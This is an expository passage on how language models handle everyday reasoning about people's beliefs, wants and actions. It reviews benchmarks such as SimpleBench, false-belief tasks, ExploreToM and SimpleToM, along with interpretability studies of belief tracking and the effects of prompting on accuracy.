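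The content of what the model writes may matter more than the length. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 meters away, 20 times under each of several conditions. The model was never right when given only the question. It was right 17 times when the prompt had it describe the situation and the task before recommending an action. In all 17 of those answers, it described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones, as getting the person there. When the prompt said what car the person had and that it was in the driveway, but didn't ask the model to state the task, the model was right six times.

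These results come from one model and one question, and accuracy fell sharply when the instructions were part of a longer prompt. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 100 right answers out of 100 when the prompt contained only those reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product might use, the model gave 0 right answers out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

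General advice to think carefully seems to help less. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step on CORE-100, and selectivity changed by no more than about 0.01. Two were already close to the human score, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B had plenty of room to improve.

### SimpleBench and the human score

SimpleBench is older than BrainBench and, unlike BrainBench, has a human score. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The standard prompt tells a model to think step by step and choose the most realistic answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. SimpleBench's creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, kept the questions private at first to prevent contamination.

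SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports an average score of 83.7% for nine people. OpenAI's o1-preview led the models in 2024 with 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro was first with 76.4% in a copy of the leaderboard from November 2025. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9%.

The benchmark's own introduction also gives Claude Fable 81.9% and describes people as still ahead of every model. The leaderboard has since moved on. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), from a company that makes a web browser, lists the scores as of September 8, 2026:

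| | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

The difference between the best models and the human average is too small to show which does better. According to Tabbit, the nine people each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if we ignore differences between the people, that sample has a margin of error of about five points either way, a range that includes every model's score in the table. All nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and other people might do better or worse. Philip originally said that people could score over 90%.

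Still, given these scores, the claim in SimpleBench's title no longer holds. In 2024, ordinary people scored twice as high as the best model on these questions, but by September 2026 the best models did at least as well as the people.

The narrower claim that models have particular weaknesses, which an average can hide, has held up better. In July 2026, several models came close to human selectivity on CORE-100 as a whole, but the ten models together still missed about a quarter of the cases where something had to be present. None of the ten was as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra Pro, so the weakness may have shrunk. SimpleBench results can't settle this, because the benchmark averages scores over all its questions and all five runs. A score of 86.6% doesn't show which questions a model misses, or whether it misses the same ones every time.

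Tests that researchers keep updating can't show whether the gap is closing either. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Wang, 2026) collects everyday questions that volunteers find by looking for mistakes in models' answers. It drops questions that models have learned to answer and adds new ones that they get wrong. This helps researchers find faults to fix, but scores could stay low for years while the models became steadily more reliable.

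## Inferring what people believe and want

The person who asks about the car wash knows where the car is, but in many situations the right answer depends on something a person doesn't know or is wrong about. Everyday psychology, which researchers often call theory of mind, is the ability to explain and predict what people do from their beliefs, wants and feelings.

Suppose Ben puts a cake in the fridge while Anna watches. He then goes out to the garden, and Anna moves the cake to a shelf. Where does Ben think the cake is?

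1. Ben put the cake in the fridge, so he believed it was there.
2. He was in the garden when Anna moved it, and nobody told him.
3. People keep a belief until they learn something that changes it, so Ben still thinks the cake is in the fridge.

The third step resembles McCarthy's law of inertia, applied to a belief instead of a cake. All three steps have exceptions, since Ben might forget, or might know that Anna always hides cakes. A question like this is called a false-belief task. The belief has to be false because otherwise someone could answer correctly just by saying where the cake is.

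Now suppose Ben glances through the kitchen window and sees the cake on the shelf, but Anna doesn't notice him.

| Event | Where the cake is | Ben's belief | Anna's belief | What Anna thinks Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben puts the cake in the fridge while Anna watches | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Ben leaves, and Anna moves the cake | shelf | fridge | shelf | fridge |
| Ben looks through the window unnoticed | shelf | shelf | shelf | fridge |

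At the end, both of them are right about the cake, but Anna is wrong about what Ben believes. A belief about the cake is a first-order belief, and a belief about someone else's belief is second-order. The last column changes only when Anna thinks Ben has learned something. If Ben realizes that she didn't see him, he has a third-order belief, and he can use it to take a slice and act surprised later.

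### How deep ordinary nesting goes

Films often require more levels than this. In the horse's-head scene from *The Godfather*, Davis and Marcus find roughly the following structure in what the audience understands:

- Hagen expected, when he planned it, that
  - Woltz would realize that
    - Hagen had someone put the head in the bed so that
      - Woltz would also realize that
        - Hagen could just as easily have him killed if he kept refusing.

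That makes three mental states, one inside another, and the audience's understanding of Hagen is a fourth. The threat depends on the inner levels. If Woltz thought a stranger had killed the horse out of cruelty, he would be horrified but would have no reason to give Hagen what he wants.

The scene also requires reasoning about purpose, not just keeping track of who saw what. Woltz can see the head, but he has to infer Hagen's purpose from what Hagen wanted before and what has happened since.

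A planning program usually gets its goal from a person, but someone following a story has to work out the characters' goals. Davis uses the 1911 theft of the *Mona Lisa* as an example. Readers infer that the thief wanted to have the painting and stay out of prison, and that the museum wanted it back.

In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic of intention that connected wants to beliefs. In their definition, someone has a persistent goal if they want something to be true later, believe it isn't true now, and won't give up until they believe it has come true or never can. So if the thief had secretly burned the painting, the museum would have kept looking for it.

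### What logics of knowledge can represent

Logicians write K<sub>John</sub>(φ) for "John knows that φ". They can put one such statement inside another, which makes it easy to write that John knows that Sara knows something. The usual way to give these statements a meaning is to consider possible worlds, the different ways things could be:

K<sub>a</sub>(φ) is true in world w ⇔ φ is true in every world that fits what a knows in w

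Suppose Sara and Tom get one card each, one a king and the other a queen. Each looks at their own card, but John sees neither. Two worlds fit what John knows, one where Sara has the king and one where Tom does, so he doesn't know who has it. But in both worlds, Sara can tell from her own card who has the king, so John knows that she knows.

Under this definition, everyone instantly knows every logical consequence of what they know. If something follows logically from what John knows, it is true in every world that fits his knowledge, so John knows it too. Davis points out that people don't know all these consequences, and that knowing them all is computationally impossible.

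The assumption does little harm in card games, where players can reasonably treat their opponents as very good reasoners. A famous puzzle also depends on it. A father tells Alice, Bob and Carol that at least one of them has mud on their forehead. Each can see only the others' foreheads. Alice says she doesn't know whether hers is muddy, then Bob says the same about his, and Carol concludes that hers is.

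Alice would have known that she was muddy if Bob and Carol were both clean. She didn't know, so at least one of those two is muddy. Bob can work this out, so if Carol were clean, he would know that he was muddy. He doesn't know, so Carol is muddy. But if Bob was just slow to work it out, Carol's conclusion doesn't follow.

Teachers need to reason about pupils whose beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose a pupil thinks that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, although she also knows that ⅖ is less than ½ and that adding a positive number to ½ makes it bigger. No possible world fits all her beliefs, so a possible-worlds logic of belief implies that she believes everything. Her teacher wants to know which rule she has misunderstood. Davis and Marcus say that nobody had a workable way to represent this kind of reasoning in 2015, although logicians had analyzed a dozen versions of the muddy children puzzle.

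Weakening the assumption is difficult. If the logic assumes nothing about people's reasoning, someone could know that Paris is in France and London is in England without knowing that London is in England and Paris is in France. If it assumes that people reason a little, it needs a rule for where they stop. Every long proof consists of small steps, so anyone who fails to reach its conclusion has missed some step that looks obvious. Davis thinks the solution is a detailed account of what different kinds of people know and can work out, but in 2017 nothing close to one existed.

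Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs took a different approach in their formal theory of commonsense psychology. As Davis describes their work on emotions, it uses causal rules with exceptions, both for what makes people feel an emotion and for what the emotion makes them do. Hobbs, in *Word Meaning and World Knowledge*, writes such default rules with a term, "etc", that stands for all the conditions nobody has listed. In this notation, a rule for the parent watching a first step could be

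wants(p, e) ∧ believes(p, e has happened) ∧ etc(p, e) ⇒ happy(p)

This brings in feelings, which the logics of knowledge leave out, and allows for a parent who is too tired to be happy. But a program with thousands of such rules could draw many conflicting conclusions about one scene. Hobbs looks for the best overall explanation, though he says that choosing the right inferences to draw from even a single word in context is far from solved.

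### The dispute over early language models

Some language models began to pass false-belief tasks, which was surprising because nobody had written rules about belief for them. The scores in this dispute come from models released between 2020 and 2024 and are now out of date.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 tasks of two classic types. In an unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as Anna did with the cake. In an unexpected-contents task, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories so that the models couldn't have memorized them.

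The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the false-belief tasks, like a child of three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, like a six-year-old. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to a nine-year-old's performance. In one task, Sam believes a bag of popcorn contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 assigned a 100% probability to "popcorn" as what she would see on opening the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" as what she believed was in it.

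*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) makes small changes to two of the stories. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and John comes back.

| Change to the story | Sensible belief | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | no reason to think chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
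| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent (a glass chest and a plastic box) | box | chest, 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
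| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

Working out what Mark believes is no harder than working out what John believes, so the last result suggests that GPT-3.5 has learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

Some of the other mistakes may have had little to do with reasoning about minds. A model that doesn't infer that people can see through transparent plastic will get Sam's belief wrong for that reason alone, and Ullman acknowledges such explanations. The answers also depended on the exact text of the prompt. When the text about the transparent bag continued "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favored popcorn, but it favored chocolate when the prompt contained an accidental extra space.

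Ullman chose the alterations by hand, so they don't show how often GPT-3.5 would fail on new stories. Ullman replies that a few failures can matter more than average performance. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), added controls for this kind of shortcut. Each task had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the person is not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

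Much of the drop from 93% to 20% could come from the stricter scoring, so it supports Ullman less than it seems to. Each story had two questions, and by Kosinski's count a model needed 16 right answers to solve one task. If a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 right only 19% of the time. GPT-4's 75% is harder to dismiss, because on the same assumption it corresponds to being right about 98% of the time, including when the person's belief is true.

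*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly, so those questions could no longer distinguish between them.

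GPT-4 did worse than people, and Llama 2 did better, at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Follow-up tests reversed the apparent ranking. Llama 2 seemed to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story, while GPT-4 could make the inference but answered too cautiously to commit to it. A model's score on one test of everyday psychology may therefore reflect a general habit of answering, as it did with "birds fly".

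Another test, FANToM, uses conversations instead of short stories. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published it in 2023, with 256 conversations in which characters leave, miss part of the discussion and come back. Models must say what a character believes about the part they missed, and who knows the answer to a question about it. They answer in several forms, including multiple choice, free text and lists of names, which makes inconsistency easy to spot. For example, a model might correctly choose what a character believes but then list her among the people who heard the part she missed. The leading models of 2023 did significantly worse than people, even with chain-of-thought prompting.

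### Newer models and deeper beliefs

ExploreToM, by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, automatically generates stories by varying who enters, who leaves, who moves an object and who tells whom about it. It then searches for combinations that models get wrong. On the hardest stories, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 9% and 0%, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). Because the test selects for difficulty, these scores don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

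Researchers have also asked about longer chains, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. A long chain isn't always difficult. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is the cake's actual location.

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure how many levels a question really has. They take each part of the chain, starting with Amy's belief, then what Amy thinks Ben believes, and so on, and find the latest event that settles it. If s<sub>j</sub> is the event that settles the first j levels, a question with k levels has an effective order of

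r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s<sub>k</sub>}|

which is the number of *different* events. In the story with the window, Anna's own belief depends on her moving the cake, and what she thinks Ben believes depends on his putting it in the fridge. Those are two events, so the effective order is two. If Ben had stayed in the kitchen and they had both watched the move, it would be one.

By this measure, older tests require much shallower reasoning than they appear to. In a sample from ExploreToM, only 6.6% of the second-order questions about locations had an effective order of two. In Hi-ToM, 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. For 85% of them, the answer was the same as the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain.

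GPT-4 also reached adult scores on a set of 70 higher-order statements. But You et al. examined the 21 true statements with at least three levels and found that, for 10 of them, the story stated the nested belief outright.

You et al. then wrote new stories with 1,000 questions that have their full effective order and 800 control questions, most of which don't. The stories include lies, mistakes and characters who secretly watch one another. In September 2026, they tested Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. The table shows the average scores of the four models and of 20 people on the full-order questions.

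| Order of belief | Models, asked directly | Models, reasoning in steps | Models, extended thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.5% | 90.3% | – | 58.3% |
| Second | 44.6% | 62.0% | – | 31.7% |
| Third | 43.6% | 49.8% | – | 58.3% |
| Fourth | 20.0% | 39.3% | 60.5% | 6.7% |
| Fifth | 21.9% | 34.8% | 57.9% | 11.7% |

People did badly, partly because they answered from memory. They read only three stories and couldn't look back at them, while the models could use the whole text when answering. So the table doesn't show that models understand people better than people do. It suggests that few adults could follow a fourth-order question about an unfamiliar story after one reading, and that a model's failure on such a question is weak evidence that it lacks common sense.

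First-order questions are a fairer test of whether models still assume, as GPT-3.5 did, that the main character is mistaken. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini scored 98%, GPT-6 Sol 94% and Claude 93%, although DeepSeek scored only 76%. A model that habitually made this assumption would not get such high scores on such varied stories, so the problem seems to be largely gone from the best models, at least when they can reason in writing.

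The second-order scores are less reassuring, because people handle second-order beliefs all the time, as Anna and Ben do. Models averaged only 62% on second-order questions, even with written steps. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could act in ways that would give characters certain beliefs. Older models did worse when the goal was a second-order belief, but newer ones performed about the same on both orders.

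The format of the questions also affected accuracy, much more for Claude than for GPT-6 Sol. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers instead of none, Claude's combined accuracy on full-order and control questions rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 55.4% to 58.3%. Guessing among seven options would be right about 14% of the time, so it can't explain Claude's score. The options may have let Claude rule out wrong answers, or its low score without them may understate what it could work out.

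More reasoning hasn't always helped. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, got 98.8% of first-order questions right but only 19.6% of fourth-order ones. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, got 60.8% of the fourth-order questions right. In their reasoning, the models sometimes assumed that a character believed an object was in its last location, although the character had already left the room.

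You et al. found a related mistake in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been right for a shorter chain. The researchers blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. For these wrong answers, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled the shorter chain, so the models had found relevant evidence, but for the wrong person's point of view.

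### How a network keeps characters' knowledge apart

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that Llama 3 70B tracks characters' beliefs in a more efficient way than keeping a separate picture of the world for each character. In their stories, two characters each fill a container that nobody can see into. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup, or answer "unknown" if asked about something a character couldn't know.

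As the network processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup in its activations at the word "coffee", rather like an address on an envelope. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network forms matching copies at the end of the text and retrieves the answer in two stages:

1. It looks back for the drink whose address matches and retrieves only that drink's mark, "second drink".
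2. It uses this mark to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. To check that the intermediate mark exists, they ran the model on another story with different drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order, which made the first drink, tea, the right answer. They then copied activations from the end of that text into the original run. When they copied from a late layer, the model answered "tea", because the word itself was already present there. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer".

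Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activations must have carried something like "first drink" rather than a particular word. This result would be hard to explain if the model were just associating Carla with coffee.

A third lookback occurs when the text says that Bob can see what Carla does. The network seems to attach a mark to that sentence and use it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. When the researchers copied these activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't, the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The evidence about exactly what the network retrieves is still preliminary because two characters aren't enough to distinguish the possibilities.

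The same basic mechanism appeared in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. But the stories were very simple, and the researchers studied only questions that the model answered correctly. The text also stated who could see whom, whereas in the cake story a reader has to work out that someone in the garden can't see a shelf in the kitchen unless he looks through the window.

### Reasoning about minds or recognizing a story

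*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work used false-belief stories. These stories are common in the text that models learn from, so a model that passes these tests might have memorized the stories, learned their usual pattern, or learned something more general.

Sahin and colleagues tested these possibilities by comparing stories about beliefs with similar problems that don't involve beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third version is a few lines of Python code that change a list. If the program made a separate copy of the list first, the copy keeps the old value, much as Alice still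 believes the truck is on Elm Avenue, but if it only gave the list a second name, both names show the new value.

The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one place in the text to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how much the answer moved toward the alternative. In Qwen2.5 14B, one group of heads in the later-middle layers responded to whether a belief, picture or copy was out of date. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects for out-of-date beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code.

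They also recorded how the first group's activations differed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, and added that difference while the model read about Alice. This changed the model's answers about her belief 111% as much as adding the difference from the belief stories did. The difference from code changed them 75% as much. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, as the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect on code that code's own difference had.

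Memorized stories can't explain these results, because the code has no characters or plot. The researchers found no heads that respond only to beliefs. In people, a region near the back of the brain's right side responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, though scientists disagree about how specialized it is. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a belief-specific mechanism in the models. They tested only two models, Qwen and Gemma 2 27B, and only first-order beliefs in three simple story patterns.

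A model could still be using a template, but only a very abstract one, such as "something recorded a fact, the fact changed, and the question is about the record". Someone who knows that template knows most of what they need to say where Ben thinks the cake is. On the classic task, knowing the form of the story is therefore closer to reasoning about the belief than it first seemed. Ullman's alterations test whether a model can also tell from ordinary clues if the person has learned about the change, which the template doesn't cover.

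Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They recommend the approach researchers use with animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations one at a time and build a case from many kinds of evidence. Ullman goes further and argues that even a machine that passes every variation of a test might not reason about minds. On this view, a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we have other reasons to think children's minds work like ours.

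The results so far support only the narrow conclusion that strong models can usually keep track of whose information is out of date. Much of everyday psychology requires a different ability. Woltz, for example, knows where the horse's head is but has to work out why someone put it there.

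## Predicting what people will do or think next

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tell a two-sentence story. Some of the chips in a sealed can of Pringles are moldy. A shopper named Mary takes the can off the shelf and heads for the checkout. They then ask three questions:

1. Is Mary aware of the mold? Probably not, because nobody can see through the can.
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? She will probably pay.
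3. She paid. Was that reasonable? Yes, because she had no way of knowing.

The first question, like a false-belief task, is about what Mary knows. The other two require taking what she knows into account without being prompted to. Someone who forgets that Mary can't see the mold will expect her to report it and may blame her for paying.

### From beliefs and wants to actions

People usually do what they think will get them what they want. Mary wants chips and believes the can contains good ones, so she buys it. A different belief or want could change what she does. If she knew about the mold but was collecting evidence against the store, she might still buy the can.

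Even when we know what someone believes and wants, several next steps are plausible. Mary might find that she has left her wallet at home, or decide at the last moment that the chips cost too much. So the task is to rank the possible continuations. In terms of probability,

P(action | percept, want) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(action | b, want) × P(b | percept)

where the percept is what the person has seen or heard, and b stands for each belief they might have as a result. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Mary somehow knows about the mold. Suppose also that shoppers who don't know pay 97% of the time and otherwise put the can back, while those who know pay 5% of the time. The probability that Mary pays is then 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 95%.

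### Scripts and if-then statements

A program needs some source for probabilities like these, or at least for a list of likely actions. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store much of this knowledge as scripts, standard sequences of events for familiar situations. In their best-known example, a customer enters a restaurant, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a program with this script reads only that Ana ordered soup and later left a tip, it can infer that someone brought the soup and that she ate it. But somebody has to write each script, and a script is less useful when something unusual happens, such as Ana finding a fly in her soup.

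*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) collected the knowledge in much smaller pieces. Each piece is an if-then statement, such as that if X compliments Y, Y will likely return the compliment. Online workers supplied 877,000 of these statements. According to *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020), they cover 24,000 short events, or about 37 statements per event.

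ATOMIC has nine types of statement. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) describes six as being about the person who acts, including what they intended, what they needed to do first, how they feel and what they will do next. The other three cover how the event affects other people, how they react and what they do next. If X compliments Y, for example, X probably wanted to be nice and Y probably feels flattered.

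No list can include every event, so Antoine Bosselut and colleagues trained a language model, COMET, to extend this one (*COMET*, 2019). The model receives an event and a type of relation and writes the missing part. For drinking coffee, for example, it supplies "pouring coffee" as something that has to happen first (*Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, 2021). People accepted up to 77.5% of the new statements COMET generated from ATOMIC, so at least a fifth were still wrong.

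Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) based a test, *SocialIQA*, on the same kinds of relation. Online workers created its 38,000 questions about social situations, each with three possible answers. In one question, reproduced in *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Tracy accidentally pressed against Austin in a small elevator. The possible reasons are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator and to get flirty with Austin. All three could explain why one person presses against another, but the words "accidentally" and "small" make squeezing in the most likely.

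To get wrong answers that sounded natural, the researchers asked workers for the right answer to a different but related question. This avoided the odd machine-written style that gave away many wrong endings in HellaSwag. In 2019 the models scored more than 20 percentage points below people. BERT did better on questions about motives and effects than on questions about how to describe someone.

### Knowing a belief and using it

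SimpleToM tests whether a model that can say what someone knows also uses that knowledge to predict and judge what they do. It has 1,147 stories and three questions about each. The first sentence of every story gives a fact, and the second has someone act without knowing it. There are ten types of story, which differ in why the person doesn't know:

- **Products:** food with a hidden defect, health products that may not work, goods that don't live up to a fancy label, and secondhand items with hidden flaws.
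- **Containers:** a labeled container that someone has reused for something else, and bags or boxes for personal belongings.
- **Private things:** parts of the body under clothing, and the contents of locked devices or accounts.
- **Unseen behavior:** unethical acts that nobody else witnessed, and bad practices behind the scenes at a business.

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer what the person could have perceived. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept a story only if three people approved every part of it, including the two possible next actions.

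Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and a later version of their paper includes GPT-5, released in August 2025. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
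| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 10% on judgments is too low to come from guessing. Llama usually called people unreasonable for ignoring something they had no way of knowing. The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain this. Rewording the judgment question and its options for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never raised a score above 30%.

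The behavior scores varied a good deal by type of story. The models did best on stories about health products, possibly because safety training makes them more sensitive to medical topics. Some models judged people more accurately in the stories about containers, which resemble the classic task with the mislabeled bag of popcorn.

The awareness scores are weak evidence that a model can infer what people know. Nobody in these stories knows the hidden fact, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that always outputs "no" would score 100%. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 91.8% and the 3-billion-parameter version only 62.1%, though the smaller model is unlikely to be better at inferring what people know.

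The format of the question also matters. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on awareness here, but 89.6% when *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about a quarter of the stories with a different prompt. Stories in which the person does know the fact, like the controls Kosinski added in 2024, would show how much of a score comes from defaulting to one answer.

Gu and colleagues left such stories out for the same reason that the classic tests use false beliefs. That is a good reason to include false-belief stories, but not to use them exclusively.

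Still, habit probably isn't the main reason the best models do well on the first question. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned nearly all its probability to the right location in a false-belief test, at every reasoning setting. Whatever explains the awareness scores, GPT-5 got more than a third of SimpleToM's behavior questions wrong. People's scores varied much less across the three kinds of question, but that comparison uses only 50 stories and one person's answer to each question.

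### What reminders and written reasoning recover

One of the stories is about Emily, who has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox. A neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward the community garden, and the model must predict whether the neighbor will offer to help carry it or keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o chose animal control, even when told to think step by step. It described what the neighbor would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but did not address whether the neighbor knew.

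The researchers then tried more specific help by reminding models of their own answer to the awareness question, telling them to think carefully about what each person is aware of, or doing both.

| Help in the prompt | GPT-4o, behavior | GPT-4o, judgment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
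| Reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and thinking about awareness | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

The models could answer nearly all the questions with both kinds of help, so the stories aren't too hard or too ambiguous. But the help also shows a model which consideration matters, and someone asking an assistant for advice about a neighbor is unlikely to remind it what the neighbor doesn't know.

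Just mentioning awareness may account for much of the improvement. Chung and colleagues tested this with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev predicted behavior correctly in 65.0% of a new set of SimpleToM stories. Adding the awareness question to the prompt without an answer raised this to 80.5%, and including Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Telling Jev that the answer was "no" in every story gave the same accuracy as using its own answers, so this experiment doesn't show that Jev benefited from working out what each person knew.

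Without such a hint, o1's high-effort setting raised its accuracy in predicting behavior only from 58.8% to 60.2%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that more reasoning effort lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini on other tests of everyday psychology.

Helping a model with one type of question can also make it worse at another. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found that a reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behavior score from 28.9% to 63.2% (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). Showing the model an answered question about a similar situation raised its behavior score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

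Newer models still have this problem, at least the cheaper ones. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, got 87.2% of the awareness questions right at its low reasoning setting, but 31.0% of the behavior and judgment questions combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off, scored 90.2% and 55.4%. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do with more time to reason. Saxena and colleagues, who also tested only small models, call that an open question.

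### From actions back to beliefs

People also infer beliefs from actions. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) compares this with predicting actions from beliefs, using a test called BigToM. GPT-4 wrote 200 sets of story parts, and the researchers combined them into 5,000 questions. In one set, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk.

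If the story includes whether Noor saw the swap, a model can reason forward from that to what she believes and what she will do. In the backward version, the story gives her next action instead, and the model has to infer from it what she believes.

The backward inference is less certain, as Mary's case shows. Suppose she puts the can back instead of paying. By Bayes' rule,

P(belief | action, want) ∝ P(action | belief, want) × P(belief)

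With the earlier numbers, the probability that she knows about the mold and puts the can back is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The probability that she doesn't know and puts it back is 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.029. So if she puts the can back, there is only about a 39% chance that she knows about the mold, even though shoppers who know nearly always put the can back.

GPT-4's results from 2023 followed the same order of difficulty. To get credit for a story, it had to answer correctly both when the person knew about the change and when they didn't. It did this for 97% of the stories when asked about beliefs, 79% when asked about actions and 40% when it had to reason backward. The other models did much worse.

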